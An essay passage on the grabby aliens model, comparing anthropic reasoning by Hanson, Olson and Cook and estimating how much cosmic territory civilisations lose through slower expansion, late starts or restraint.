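Hanson's group and Olson both estimate that expanding civilisations already occupy roughly half of the universe, but they reason differently. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random member of some class of civilisations. Our early date then needs an explanation, because most members of the class would otherwise come later. Olson uses the self-indication assumption, which favours theories that make a civilisation like ours more likely to arise now, however many arise later. Olson's estimate therefore doesn't depend on whether planets around small, long-lived stars will be habitable trillions of years from now, while the argument from our early date depends heavily on it.

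In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook replicated the 2021 model and combined it with Olson's work. Cook compared the results under both assumptions and under a third approach, based on decision theory, which evaluates choices directly without first asking which civilisation we are likely to be. In reply to a reader, Cook gave a median chance of about 2.5 in a million that grabby aliens reach us in the next thousand years. This result used the self-indication assumption, started from an 80% chance that we aren't alone, and supposed that grabby aliens are hiding. At a constant rate, it would mean an average wait of about 400 million years, within the range that Hanson's group gave for a first meeting.

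### What the models leave out

None of these models includes competition between a value-seeking agent and an expansion-only one. Hanson and colleagues give every grabby civilisation the same speed and assume only that, when two meet, one or another keeps control of the space, whether they fight or keep a peaceful border. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) likewise assumes that all ambitious civilisations expand at a similar speed. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2015) lists uniform behaviour among its limitations.

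Olson's first model is the exception, because it lets competitors differ in speed, in how long they take to transform a region and in how fast they burn its resources. In one example, civilisations that expand at half the speed of light compete with others that expand at 1% of it but appear 100,000 times as often. The two types are nearly evenly matched, because the space each takes depends on its birth rate multiplied by the cube of its speed.

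This rule gives a rough estimate of how much space slower civilisations lose. If value-seeking and expansion-only civilisations are equally common and differ only in that the value-seekers are 1% slower, the value-seekers end up with 49.2% of all the space that anyone claims. If they are 10% slower, they get 42%. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* also compares a strategy that moves at 50% of light speed and transforms each region in 10 million years with one that moves at 52% but takes 100 million years. The faster strategy does better for civilisations that start early, while the one with the shorter delay does better for those that start late, when space is already crowded.

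But in this model, the rate at which a civilisation burns resources doesn't affect how fast it expands. An expansion-only agent therefore can't gain speed by burning a galaxy, which is the advantage that Carlsmith fears. The model also doesn't allow anyone to retake a region. Olson suggests that a civilisation might expand to build a brain a billion light years across, or because someone carelessly switched on an AI with a crude goal such as maximising performance, and the equations are the same in both cases. These models can help to estimate whether rivals exist and how far away they are, but they don't help to resolve the disagreement between Shulman and Hanson about values.

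### What distance changes

Tiny speed penalties can be ruinous when rivals start 10 light years apart, as Shulman's do, but alien rivals should almost never be so close. In the unluckiest 1% of cases in the table, a civilisation first meets another after 6 to 19 million years, so up to 9 to 19 million light years separate it from the other's frontier when it starts. The model is less reliable at this range because galaxies cluster. Still, a rival 10 light years away would almost certainly have come from the same home civilisation.

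Neither Hanson's group nor Olson calculates how much territory a single civilisation with distant neighbours on every side would lose because of a handicap, but simple geometry gives an estimate. Suppose it has six rivals at equal distances, one in each direction, and everyone keeps what they reach first. If it is 1% slower than all of them, it loses about 2.5% of the territory it would otherwise have had, and if it is 10% slower, it loses about 22%. These losses are the same whether the rivals are a million or a billion light years away. A penalty of a trillionth, which was Shulman's estimate for the extra instruction, makes no noticeable difference.

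How much a civilisation loses by starting late does depend on distance. The next table uses the same six rivals and ignores cosmic expansion. The meeting times are those expected if the civilisation launches now.

| Delay before launch | Territory lost if rivals would meet it in 200 million years | Territory lost if they would meet it in 2 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 1% | 0.1% |
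| 10 million years | 9% | 1% |
| 100 million years | 64% | 9% |
| 400 million years | Everything | 32% |

Real losses would be smaller if only one neighbour were that close. On Ord's figures, a civilisation with no rivals would lose only about 2% by waiting 100 million years. A value-seeker could therefore reflect for a million years without losing much, even if the grabby model is right, but waiting 100 million years could be disastrous.

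If the model is right, even a value-seeker that expands without any handicap gets at most about a thousandth of the affectable universe, and other civilisations decide what happens to nearly all the rest. If it cares about good lives wherever they occur, the proportion of those civilisations that are expansion-only matters far more to it than whether its own probes fly 1% slower. Buhler's argument about selection between civilisations concerns that proportion, but he found no strong reason to think the effect is large.

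### Whether anyone is out there

Carlsmith finds the reasoning behind the grabby model "very fancy" and thinks the rarity of life explains the empty sky more naturally, though he admits he could be wrong.

The view that we are alone in the affectable universe is closer to the grabby model than it sounds. Hanson and colleagues conclude that planets like ours are as rare as one in a million galaxies. For us to be alone among the 20 billion galaxies of Ord's affectable universe, such planets would have to be about 20,000 times rarer still. That isn't a large adjustment, given how little we know about how common they are. Olson thought that, before taking our own existence into account, we had essentially no way to tell whether the birth rate of aggressive expanders was nearer 10 or 10⁻¹⁰ in his units. He also allowed that there may be none.

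The case for rivals thus depends on how much we can learn from our own date. A short calculation shows what the date can and can't tell us. Suppose aliens are certain to reach Earth at some time *T*, but we have no idea even of its order of magnitude, so that we give every factor of ten the same weight. A civilisation that needs *n* hard steps and has to appear before *T* is most likely to appear shortly before it. Since we appeared at time *t*, Bayes' theorem gives

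chance that *T* is later than *x* = (*t*/*x*)ⁿ

There are even odds that the aliens arrive within the next 1.7 billion years if the power is six, or within about 800 million years if it is twelve. If we expanded too, we would meet them in roughly half that time, which agrees well with the 2021 estimates. But the calculation assumes that aliens are coming. To show that they exist at all, we would need to show that it would be surprising for humanity to have appeared so early without them.

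One objection is that planets around small stars may be uninhabitable. Many astronomers suspect this because of flares or tidal locking, which keeps one side of a planet always facing its star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this removes the puzzle only if small stars are almost completely ruled out, which assumes life can only develop in much the way it did on Earth. Yet by their own figures, if habitable planets last no longer than about 10 billion years, our early date is roughly a one-in-ten coincidence, which is too weak to support much of an argument about the whole universe.

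Another objection concerns the class from which we are supposed to be a random draw. Hanson's group counts civilisations that have not yet expanded. If we instead counted individual people, including the inhabitants of colonies, our position would be extremely unusual in a universe about to fill with Eudaimonians, since almost everybody would live in a colony, but not in one about to fill with mindless expanders. Anyone who reasons this way should take our position as evidence against a future full of happy colonists. Milan Cirkovic and Amedeo Balbi have criticised the more general idea that we should expect to be typical in time.

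Olson's method avoids both problems, but it relies on the self-indication assumption, which gives a confident answer almost regardless of prior beliefs. In a well-known thought experiment, a philosopher who trusts this assumption keeps betting that life is plentiful even as experimental evidence against it accumulates. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson calls the assumption the weakest link in his argument and says it wouldn't be a huge surprise if another approach turned out to be right.

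Rivals could also exist but be hard to see. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests that selection on a cosmic scale may wipe out species that advertise themselves, and that cautious species would keep quiet for fear of this. Olson mentions civilisations that expand in secret until late in cosmic history. A value-seeker saving its stars for later could hide its expansion fairly easily. An expansion-only agent couldn't, because it burns whatever it reaches and would give off detectable waste heat. The absence of visible rivals is therefore stronger evidence against expansion-only agents than against patient ones, unless expansion-only agents travel so fast that we would see them only just before they arrived.

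### The dilemma of restraint

Carlsmith conceded that a civilisation restraining competition at home could later lose to power-maximising aliens. He saw this as what happens when nobody has managed to prevent the competition.

The severity of the dilemma depends on the kind of restraint. If a civilisation spent a thousand years building institutions to ban expansion-only agents and then expanded at full speed, it would lose about 0.001% of its territory, even with rivals only 200 million years from contact. But if it never left home, Hanson's group estimates that aliens would arrive in roughly 400 million to 4 billion years, having already taken everything around it.

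Limits on weapons fall somewhere between the two. A civilisation could expand at full speed while disarmed and build weapons when it saw a rival approaching. If the rival starts a billion light years away and moves at 99% of light speed, the light from its launch arrives about 10 million years before its probes. An industry that can dismantle planets in decades would have plenty of time to prepare. But colonies closer to the rival would get less warning, and a rule against weapons that every colony had obeyed for a billion years might be hard to repeal in time. The outcome would then depend on whether a civilisation can hold the territory it has settled.

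Aliens that expand through space aren't necessarily expansion-only, because they may value other things too. A society that banned expansion-only agents and then sent out probes as fast as it could would look much the same from a distance as one without a ban. A civilisation that met aliens with other values might have something to bargain over with them.

The possibility of aliens also makes it riskier for factions at home to divide the sky and then send slower probes. If there are faster rivals on all sides, factions that fly 10% slower would lose about a fifth of the territory they could have had. On Sandberg's figures, launching probes takes a tiny share of the resources they can reach, so the fuel saved would hardly ever be worth that much territory. The factions would do better to agree on a border and still fly as fast as they could.
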